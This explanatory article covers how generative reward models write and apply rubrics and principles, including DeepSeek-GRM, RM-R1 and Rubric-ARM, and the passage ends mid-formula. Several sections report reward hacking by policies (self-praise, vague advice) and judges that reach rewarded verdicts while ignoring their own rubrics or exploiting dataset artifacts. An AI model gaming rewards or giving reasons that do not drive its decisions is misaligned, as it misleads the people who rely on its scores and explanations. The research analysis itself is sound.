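# Generative reward models that grade by rubrics and principles: who writes the criteria, and can users change them?

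## What is a generative reward model, and why give it explicit criteria?

A reward model scores a language model's answers. In training, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses these scores to adjust the language model (here called the *policy*) so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from human preferences. When the language model is in use, a developer can also sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection).

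A program can grade some answers without a reward model, by running tests on code or comparing a number with an answer key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers work only where a ground-truth answer is available. A letter of condolence has no such answer, so a learned model has to judge it in the reader's place.

A scalar reward model, the older and still common design, outputs a number with no reasoning. A generative reward model writes a judgement in ordinary language, and software extracts the score or preference from the text. Many generative reward models also judge by explicit criteria, such as "prefer concise answers", which a person supplies or the model writes itself.

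### How preference pairs train a scalar reward model

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. Developers copy a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs one number, and train the result on many such pairs. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two numbers into the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$:

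$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores counts: a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

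$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

so each pair pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's.

The preference label records which answer won, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this in terms of features. Let $z$ list an answer's qualities (accuracy, brevity, tone and so on) and let $w$ hold the weight of each. The scalar score is then at best an approximation of $w^\top z$, and a preference pair doesn't show which quality decided the choice or how much that quality counted. The model has to infer this from patterns across the whole dataset.

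Those regularities can mislead. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence on quantum superposition scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, which they attributed to its length.

### One question, two right answers

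Sometimes, though, users want a long answer. Suppose someone asks why ice floats. Answer A is "Ice is less dense than liquid water." Answer B adds that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice, so water expands by about 9% when it freezes, and that a floating block sinks only until it has displaced its own weight in water, which leaves about a tenth of it above the surface. Both are correct, but A is better under the principle "be concise" and B is better under "explain fully". *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a customer service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail.

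A scalar model would need $r(x,A) > r(x,B)$ for the one principle and $r(x,B) > r(x,A)$ for the other, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Training on mixed labels does not escape this. Say a share $q$ of the labellers wanted concision and the rest wanted a full explanation, and write $d$ for $r(x,A)-r(x,B)$. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-\,q\log\sigma(d)\;-\;(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

and its minimum lies where $\sigma(d)=q$. If 70% wanted concision, $d$ settles near 0.85. The model then ranks A above B for everybody, including the three in ten for whom that is the wrong way round. More labels would only pin down the 70% more precisely.

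A scalar model can already take account of a wish stated in the prompt. If the user types "explain briefly why ice floats", the request for brevity is part of $x$, and the model can score the answers accordingly. The difficulty is with wishes that never reach the prompt, such as a company's house style or the guidelines given to the labellers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, and they proved what Bradley-Terry training does with it. In the limit of unlimited data, the learned scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers,

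$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}\Pr(a \succ b)$$

with the probabilities averaged over everyone who supplied labels. So the training amounts to an election, and one that counts wins without regard to how much each voter had at stake. Their illustration is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather see something other than information on the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The grant loses the vote, and the students who depend on it lose far more than the others gain.

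A real example is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which labellers compared answers for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in another. A developer who trains one scalar model on both parts merges the two criteria without giving the model any information about which one applied to each pair.

The formula can fail to fit even a single labeller's preferences. Someone might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone, and C over A for its brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that $n$ answers have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, while the model has only $n-1$ free parameters to fit them. With ten answers, 9 parameters have to fit 45 probabilities.

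### What changes when the reward model writes

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, dropped the scoring layer. They prompted an ordinary language model with a question and two answers, had it reason in text, and read its choice from a marker at the end. They tested this on a held-out part of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. Before any training for the task, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the labels 67.75% of the time when it reasoned first and 52.25% when it answered directly. After training, the best generative versions and the Bradley-Terry model all scored around 73 to 74%, so generating text had no advantage over a scalar score on familiar data. On data unlike the training set, Mahan and colleagues report that the generative models did better by 10 to 45%.

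In one of their transcripts, a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One assistant answers "Dolphin and shark." The other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge worked through factors from its instructions (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth) and judged the longer answer more comprehensive. The trained judge picked the short one because the question had asked for two. Both judges wrote down criteria but differed on which ones mattered.

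Text also has a practical advantage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a scalar model returns the same number however often a developer runs it, while a generative model can produce several different judgements of the same answers, and the developer can add up their scores. They also distinguish a semi-scalar design, which writes a critique and then outputs a number from a separate scoring layer. Writing text takes time and computing power, and it takes a considerable amount of both in reinforcement learning, where the reward model may have to score a very large number of answers.

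### Writing the criteria and applying them

A judgement by explicit criteria has two steps. Write $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ for the answers under judgement, $p=(p_1,\dots,p_m)$ for the criteria, $j$ for the text of the judgement and $s$ for the scores or preference in it. Then

$$p \sim G(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad j \sim J(\cdot \mid x, y, p), \qquad s = \mathrm{extract}(j)$$

$G$ writes the criteria $p$, given the prompt $x$ and the answers. $J$ then applies the criteria, given the same prompt and answers. When a user or developer supplies $p$, $G$ is not needed and $J$ is unchanged. One language model can perform both steps, as in the system by Liu, Wang and colleagues, or two models can share the work. Some systems let $G$ read only the prompt. Whether $G$ sees the answers matters because a model that has seen them can write criteria to suit the one it is about to favour.

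In this notation the ice example has a solution, because $J$ should return A when $p$ = "be concise" and B when $p$ = "explain fully". A scalar reward model corresponds to a $J$ that ignores $p$. Separating $p$ from $J$ also helps locate errors, since either the criteria were wrong for the case or $J$ misapplied good ones. A researcher can find out which by holding $J$ fixed and swapping $p$.

A *principle* is a criterion general enough to apply to many prompts, such as "be concise". A *rubric* is a list of grading criteria, often written for one prompt and sometimes weighted. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the word "rubric" to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they break down the grade. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric scores separate dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity. An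 atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the answer mention density?"

Several criteria then have to yield one reward. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, describes two ways to do this. With explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion and a formula combines the scores, usually as a weighted average. Suppose answer A earns 5 for brevity and 2 for completeness, and B earns 2 and 5. If brevity weighs twice as much as completeness, A wins by 4 to 3. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. Setting the weights therefore gives someone as much say as writing the criteria. A plain average also fails when one criterion should act as a veto, as safety often should. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the entire rubric and produces one score. This can capture interactions such as vetoes, but nobody can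 inspect how the model weighs the criteria.

### Forms of scoring, position bias and GRPO

A pointwise reward model gives each answer its own score, a pairwise model picks the better of two, and a listwise model ranks several together. A pairwise model cannot easily grade a single answer, and it needs 28 judgements to compare every pair among eight answers. A pointwise model can still consider several answers at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues put all the answers into one prompt and extract a separate score for each from a single critique.

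When a judge sees several answers in one prompt, it can favour an answer because of where it appears, which is called position bias. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) guard against this by running every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the judge picks A in one order and B in the other, they count the verdict as wrong, since the judge was guessing or could not tell the answers apart. Another remedy is to shuffle the answers before each of several samples and then add up the scores.

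Many recent generative reward models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model produces $K$ outputs for the same input, and each output $i$ earns a reward $R_i$. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

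Suppose four judgements of one preference pair each get a reward of 1 for agreeing with the label or 0 for disagreeing. If three agree, each of those gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Training makes the three more probable and the fourth less probable, with a cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting far from a reference model. If all four agree, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal. GRPO can be used to train the reward model, whose outputs are judgements, or the policy, whose outputs are the answers that the reward model scores.

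### Three forerunners

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used written principles to train an assistant to avoid harm without collecting human labels for harm. The researchers sampled two answers to a harmful prompt and had a language model choose the better one according to a principle from a short list, the "constitution". They mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness and trained an ordinary preference model on both to serve as the reward model. The principles shape this model's training labels but are not part of its input, so anyone who wants to change a principle has to relabel the data and retrain the model. Bai and colleagues say that they chose the principles, around ten of them, in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work.

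In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) moved the principles into the reward model's input. They had a language model compare pairs of answers under each principle in a list. For every training example, they then drew a few principles at random, negated some, and took the label from whichever principle separated the two answers most sharply. The same pair could thus carry opposite labels under different instructions, as the ice example requires.

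The principles proved useful during reinforcement learning, when the policy began *reward hacking*, raising its score without improving in the way its developers intended. It praised its own answers, gave vague advice in place of solutions, and added needless lessons. Sun and colleagues wrote one new principle against each habit and kept the same reward model, instead of collecting new preference data, the standard practice. Their 70-billion-parameter assistant scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, against 6.9 for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which had used more than 1.4 million human preference labels.

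That result measures the assistant, so it is indirect evidence that the reward model followed its principles. Under the negative version of SALMON's "Concise" principle, the answer should "circumvent directly addressing the task". That describes evasion, so a reward model could learn it perfectly without learning to favour a full explanation. SALMON's reward model was also still scalar, taking principles as input but returning only a number.

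*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) added written feedback. The researchers wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand, then had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000 and generate 100,000 answers with matching feedback and scores. They used this data to train a 13-billion-parameter model. It takes an instruction, an answer, a rubric from the user and a reference answer that deserves full marks, then writes feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5. Across 45 rubrics, its scores correlated with those of human evaluators at 0.897, about the same as GPT-4's 0.882 and far above GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.392. The reference answer helps the model by showing what the rubric means, but a user who wants to grade by an unusual standard must supply that answer as well as the standard.

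### Where the criteria come from

By 2025 researchers were drawing criteria for generative reward models from three main sources. The model can write its own for each case, as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 do. This requires no human labour and fits the criteria to the prompt, but Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward masked by fluent feedback. People can also write the criteria for a judge trained to follow whatever principle it receives, as in RewardAnything. Finally, developers can reconstruct the standard that labellers used for an existing dataset and pair this *pseudo-rubric* with the old labels, as the developers of R3 did.

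Comparisons between these approaches lean on four general benchmarks:

- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench, from Liu, Yao and colleagues, tests whether it catches subtle errors when a wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one.
- JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, tests whether a judge can find the objectively correct answer in 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
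- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tests mainly the choice of one right answer out of four across six domains, mostly on new prompts from real users.

All four benchmarks fix the right verdicts in advance. RewardBench 2 comes closest to the ice example. Its Ties domain asks questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a good reward model should score them about equally. But no item in any of the four benchmarks includes a principle that would reverse the ranking, so a judge that ignored $p$ could still get a perfect score.

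## How does a reward model learn to write its own criteria?

Preference pairs don't include criteria, so a developer has no examples for training a model to write good criteria. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, two systems from 2025, handle this in much the same way. The model writes criteria, applies them and gives a verdict. Training then makes the whole text more probable if the verdict agrees with the label.

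### A pilot test with filtered principles

Before building DeepSeek-GRM, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether principles help a model judge answers. They used the 456 answer pairs in Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench, and pairs from IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions. Four times per item, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers by them. The researchers kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, then judged the items with no principles, with principles they wrote themselves, and with the filtered principles.

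| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

This in effect holds $J$ fixed and swaps $p$. Compared with no principles, GPT-4o's own principles changed its Chat Hard score by the equivalent of one pair, while the filtered principles raised it by 1.7 points, or about eight pairs. Gemma gained far more on Chat Hard, though its own principles did not improve its IFEval score.

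The effect is small for GPT-4o, and the filter can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct verdict for each test item. But the pilot gave the researchers a target for training. GPT-4o sometimes wrote helpful principles, so a training method only had to make them more frequent.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. A single language model serves as both $G$ and $J$. It is prompted with the conversation and all the answers, and in one output it writes a list of weighted criteria, an analysis, and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

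The prompt lists four criteria that the researchers wrote (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), and the model adds others to suit the case. Under "level of detail", an answer that gives a simple conclusion with no explanation belongs in the lowest band, with 1 or 2 points. The one-sentence answer about why ice floats would start at a disadvantage, even if the user wanted one sentence.

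Training starts with *rejective fine-tuning*, which teaches the model the format. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each item three times. The researchers threw out every judgement that failed to give the labelled best answer the highest score. They also threw out items that DeepSeek-V2.5 got right all three times, since these were too easy to be useful for training.

The model kept getting some hard items wrong, so the researchers also sampled judgements with a hint, naming the best answer in the prompt, and again kept only the correct ones. Because the prompt already gave the conclusion, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The two kinds of sampling produced 186,000 judgements, and the researchers trained Gemma-2-27B on these and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

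The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 items. The model writes four judgements of each item, and judgement $i$ earns

$$R_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the labelled best answer gets the highest score, with no tie}\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Some training items give the model a single answer to grade, for a question with a known solution. The model should score the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. It receives a reward of +1 for the right score and −1 for the wrong one. Replacing the −1 with 0 would make no difference, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

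The researchers gave no reward for correct formatting and instead used a heavier penalty for drifting from the reference model. They found that the model collapsed on some kinds of items, such as ordinary chat, when the penalty was too light.

The label can influence the criteria because the criteria are part of the output. If output $o_i$ consists of criteria $p_i$ followed by judgement $j_i$, then, leaving aside GRPO's cap and penalty, the update pushes the model in the direction

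$$\hat{A}_i\,\nabla\log G(p_i\mid x,y)\;+\;\hat{A}_i\,\nabla\log J(j_i\mid x,y,p_i)$$

The same advantage $\hat{A}_i$ multiplies both terms, so when a verdict is correct, the criteria and the reasoning that follows them both become more probable. Over many items, the model should become more likely to write criteria that tend to produce correct verdicts.

### Voting over several judgements

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers several times, in a new order each time, and add up the scores. If $S_{i,t}$ is the score of answer $i$ in sample $t$, its final score after $k$ samples is

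$$S_i^{*}=\sum_{t=1}^{k}S_{i,t}$$

Summing the scores makes the scale finer, since one judgement allows only ten different scores, while three allow any whole-number total from 3 to 30.

Liu and colleagues give a real example of a vote with three samples. The user wants a JavaScript function for a number sequence in which the value at position 3 should be 8. One function returns 8, and the other adds an extra term and returns 11.

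| Sample | Faulty function | Correct function | Meta score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first critique reported a mistake in both functions, although only one has a mistake, and gave them equal scores. The other two critiques identified the real error, so the correct function has the higher total score, 27 to 20.

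The last column comes from a *meta reward model*, a separate scalar model that reads each set of principles with its critique and estimates whether the verdict is right. It was trained on past judgements, each labelled by whether it picked the right answer. The program keeps only the judgements with the highest meta scores, by default the top half. Keeping the best two here would drop the mistaken critique and leave totals of 12 and 19.

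In the example Liu and colleagues give, the vote corrected an error of $J$, because the model read the code better in some samples than in others. All three samples gave the correctness of the sequence a weight of 40%, and the second and third used the same four criteria with the same weights. The example fits less well with Liu and colleagues' own explanation, which is that voting helps because the principles vary and each offers another perspective on the answers.

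### What DeepSeek-GRM achieved

The researchers tested the model on three benchmarks: RewardBench, PPE and RMB. One part of PPE uses human preferences, and another uses questions with known right answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in many situations. For comparison, the researchers trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model from the same base model on nearly the same preference data.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Mean |
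| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar model, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes and meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 votes add 3.1 points, or 4.9 with the meta model. Their baseline is 67.9, the mean score for one judgement sampled with some randomness. A single judgement without randomness, where the model always picks its most likely next word, scores 69.9. Against that baseline, 32 votes add 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the meta model. Most of the gain comes from the first eight votes, which reach 70.6, or 72.0 with the meta model, so the last 24 add less than a point. RubricBench, a 2026 benchmark of human-written and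 self-generated rubrics, likewise found that sampling more rubrics does not help.

On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 with 32 votes, and a 671-billion-parameter version that judged once scored 88.4. The larger version had shorter fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't cleanly compare adding votes with using a bigger model.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. The mean score fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without principle writing, and to 68.8 without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 2.6 points to a model trained without the rejective samples, raising it from 66.1 to 68.7, compared with 1.1 points for the model that had the full fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, unhinted judgements helped more than hinted ones, perhaps because the hinted ones contained shortcuts.

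The 2.4-point gain from writing principles could mean that the model had learned to write better criteria, or only that it reasons better after writing some. In another experiment, GPT-4o scored 78.1 on Chat Hard when it judged by DeepSeek-GRM's principles, against 75.9 with its own and 77.8 with the filtered ones. DeepSeek-GRM had written its principles without access to the correct verdicts. This result is the study's best evidence that training improved $G$ as well as $J$, but it leaves some doubt. DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes its principles, so they can contain a clue to which answer it favours, and GPT-4o may have used that clue.

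On PPE Correctness, where the questions have known answers, DeepSeek-GRM scored below the scalar model even with 32 votes and the meta model. When the researchers put the right answer in its prompt, its score rose from 59.8 to 91.6. They also checked ten wrong judgements from each benchmark by hand and found that the principles were sound in most of them, though the weights were sometimes wrong. The model mainly failed at applying the principles, for instance in counting, matching patterns or judging claims that need expert knowledge, and on such questions knowing the answer helps a judge more than a better rubric does.

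### RM-R1: a rubric for chat, a solution for reasoning

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instruct a pairwise judge to start by classifying the task as "chat" or "reasoning". For a chat task, the judge writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies its choices and compares the answers using the rubric, quoting or paraphrasing them as evidence. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, it first solves the problem and then checks both answers against its own solution.

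Training has two stages here as well. The researchers first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write judgements for the model to imitate, a technique known as *distillation*. About a quarter were wrong, mostly on the harder chat tasks. The researchers gave each of these to OpenAI's o3 to correct, along with the right verdict, so o3 knew the verdict before it wrote the reasons, as with DeepSeek's hints. The model learned from about 8,700 such judgements and was then trained with GRPO on 64,000 preference pairs, writing seven judgements for each pair. A judgement received +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if not.

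The example they print has a user asking for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A lists eleven symptoms without comment. Chatbot B describes the disease, explains seven symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor. A 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 wrote this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of information | 40% |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% |
| Clarity and organisation | 20% |
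| Helpfulness for the user | 10% |

The distilled model justified the first weight by saying that correct medical information is important, and it chose B. A version that had skipped distillation gave 40% to relevance, 30% to comprehensiveness and 30% to clarity. It left accuracy out of its rubric and chose A, the longer list. Chen and colleagues attribute the better rubric to distillation, because reinforcement learning alone often fails to discover good rubrics, especially in smaller models.

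To measure what each part of the method contributes, they built it up in steps on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested every version on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
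| + sorting into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (the full RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The prompt used in that training already told the model to compare the answers in writing before giving a verdict, so the 0.6-point gain in the next row measures what a rubric adds to free-form reasoning. A rubric ought to matter most in Chat and Chat Hard, where it adds about two correct verdicts among Chat's 358 pairs and five among Chat Hard's 456.

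RewardBench may understate the value of rubrics, since written reasoning barely raises scores on it. A version of the same model trained to output only the verdict scored 90.9, half a point below the full RM-R1. On RMB, the verdict-only version scored 65.9 and the full RM-R1 scored 73.0. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the step-by-step comparison on RMB, so it is unclear how much of that seven-point gap comes from the rubrics and how much from the rest of the reasoning.

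They also trained judges from models that already specialised in long reasoning, using reinforcement learning alone. In the prompt they print for these judges, they ask for a verdict and don't mention a rubric. The largest of these judges had the highest average in the comparison across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, at 81.5, against 81.2 for the largest judge with the rubric prompt. It scored higher than the rubric judge on RM-Bench (83.9 to 79.1), which has many mathematics and code items, but lower on RMB (69.8 to 73.0). That fits the idea that rubrics help more with chat, but the two judges also started from different base models. Both beat the best scalar model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 78.8.

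### The reward depends only on the verdict

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 earn their rewards in the same way. If the verdict matches the label the reward is +1, and if it doesn't the reward is −1. The criteria do not enter into the calculation. For a given set of criteria $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y,p]=2\Pr(\text{right verdict}\mid x,y,p)-1$$

so two rubrics that lead to the right verdict equally often are worth the same, however different their quality. Suppose the label for the ice question favours the long answer. A model that writes "explain fully" and picks the long answer earns +1. So does a model that writes "prefer answers that contain a percentage". So does a model that writes "be concise" and then ignores its own criterion. But a model that writes "be concise" and faithfully picks the short answer earns −1. When the rubric and the label disagree, training rewards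 the judge for disobeying the rubric. A user who later supplies a principle of their own depends on the opposite habit.

Training favours good criteria to some extent, as the transfer of principles to GPT-4o suggests. If $J$ relies on the rubric, better rubrics produce more correct verdicts, so training makes them more likely. Once $J$ stops relying on the rubric, the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ no longer depends on which criteria the model wrote. The updates to $G$ then cancel out on average, and a rubric that doesn't affect the verdict stays as it is.

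The vote on the JavaScript functions shows signs of such decoration. In the first and third samples, DeepSeek-GRM wrote four weighted criteria for this problem. It then gave scores for the four standing criteria from its prompt (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance), followed by an overall score. The weights do not appear in the scoring. The third sample still reached the right verdict and would have earned full reward in training.

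RM-R1's judgement on sickle-cell disease has a sound rubric and a reasonable verdict, but some of its reasons are wrong. It marked Chatbot A down for listing vision loss as a symptom, although sickled cells can block the blood vessels of the eye and damage sight. It praised Chatbot B's seven symptoms as more representative, although B leaves out jaundice and swollen hands and feet, which are common signs that A includes. It didn't mention the strongest point in B's favour, which is that B describes pain in the limbs, back and abdomen, the hallmark of the disease, while A mentions only painful skin lesions. The rubric gave accuracy a weight of 40%, but RM-R1 made mistakes in judging it, and a reward based only on the verdict could not have reflected those mistakes.

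*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with one a person had written for the same preference pair. A 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, one of those trained from a reasoning model, combined a right verdict with a flawed critique 44.24% of the time, compared with 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. These figures probably include some good critiques, because a critique can be sound and still differ from the human one. The same mismatch was very rare in mathematics. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, but a maths problem has a vast number of possible answers, and bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

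A dataset can also reward a shortcut unrelated to quality. While preparing data for RM-R1, Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a popular preference dataset, the rejected answers consistently contained a stray formatting marker and the preferred ones did not. A judge could have scored +1 on all of those pairs by checking for the marker, whatever rubric it wrote. The researchers removed the pairs, but would have left them in if they hadn't noticed the pattern.

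The labels can be doubtful. Liu and colleagues list as a failure a case in which a user asked for cryptocurrency tips with live prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. One answer admitted that it had no access to live data and explained where to find it, while the other gave a new list of prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first answer by 7 to 5, but the list was labelled as better, so this judgement would have earned −1 during training.

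### Rubric-ARM: separating the writer from the judge

By 2026 researchers were training $G$ and $J$ as separate models. The main example is Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Both of its models start from Qwen3-8B. The rubric writer reads only the prompt. The judge then reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, and chooses one answer.

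After a warm-up in which both models imitate synthetic examples, they take turns to learn:

1. The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric for each prompt. The judge trains on these stored rubrics with GRPO. It earns 1 for choosing the labelled answer, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion with an explanation before it decides.
2. The judge stays fixed and the writer trains. The writer produces several rubrics for a prompt, the judge gives one verdict under each, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not.

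The cycle then repeats on a new portion of the data. Xu and colleagues explain the order by the noise in the writer's training signal. Let $q(p)$ be the probability that the judge is right under rubric $p$, and let $u(p)=\nabla\log G(p\mid x)$ be the direction that makes $p$ more probable. The variance of the writer's update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(p)\,(1-q(p))\,\lVert u(p)\rVert^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(q(p)\,u(p)\big)$$

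One source of noise is a judge that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong under the same rubric. If $q$ is the probability that the judge is right, the factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, so training the judge first helps. The other source is variation between rubrics, which is absent from the judge's training while the stored rubrics stay fixed. The average score fell from 74.8 to 72.4 when the rubric writer was trained first, and from 74.8 to 72.6 when the format reward was removed.

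Those averages cover ten test sets. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 58.9. Rubric-RM, an earlier system with a separate writer and judge but no reinforcement learning, averaged 70.1, and a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 74.0. Rubric-ARM is also fast because its rubrics and judgements are short. It took 33.5 seconds for 100 prompts, while a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 with the rubric prompt took 260 seconds.

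Half of the ten test sets check whether answers obey explicit instructions, so a rubric for them can take its criteria straight from the prompt. In one published example, a user makes general remarks about war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's rubric writer set a "hard rule" that the answer must address thumb wars directly, and its judge rejected an answer about armed conflict. Given the same pair of answers, another judge chose the one about armed conflict, and a third reached no decision. On HelpSteer3, which covers more general preferences, Rubric-ARM scored 69.8, below the larger RM-R1's 75.6.

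Separating the writer from the judge improves the writer's training signal. When the judge is fixed, a difference in reward between two rubrics for the same prompt can come only from the rubrics, whereas in DeepSeek-GRM it can also come from a lucky or careless critique. Hiding the answers from the writer prevents the crudest rationalisation, which is choosing criteria to fit an answer it already prefers. The format reward requires the judge to at least mention each criterion.

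The incentive is otherwise the same, because a rubric is still rewarded when it leads to a verdict that matches the label. If the people who labelled the data tended to prefer long answers, then "the response should be comprehensive" will be rewarded on many prompts, including ones where the user wanted one line. A writer that can't see the answers may rely on such general criteria even more, since its rubrics have to work on average. And if the judge ignores the rubric, all the rubrics for a prompt lead to the same verdict, their advantages are zero, and the writer learns nothing. The format reward does not prevent this, because a judge can comment on every criterion and still decide on other grounds. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that uses pointwise scoring and tries to solve a separate problem, the ties that arise from adding up yes-or-no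 criteria.

### Adding a reward for the reasons

To change the incentive, the reward has to depend on what the judge writes before its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes to do this by multiplication:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}}\times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

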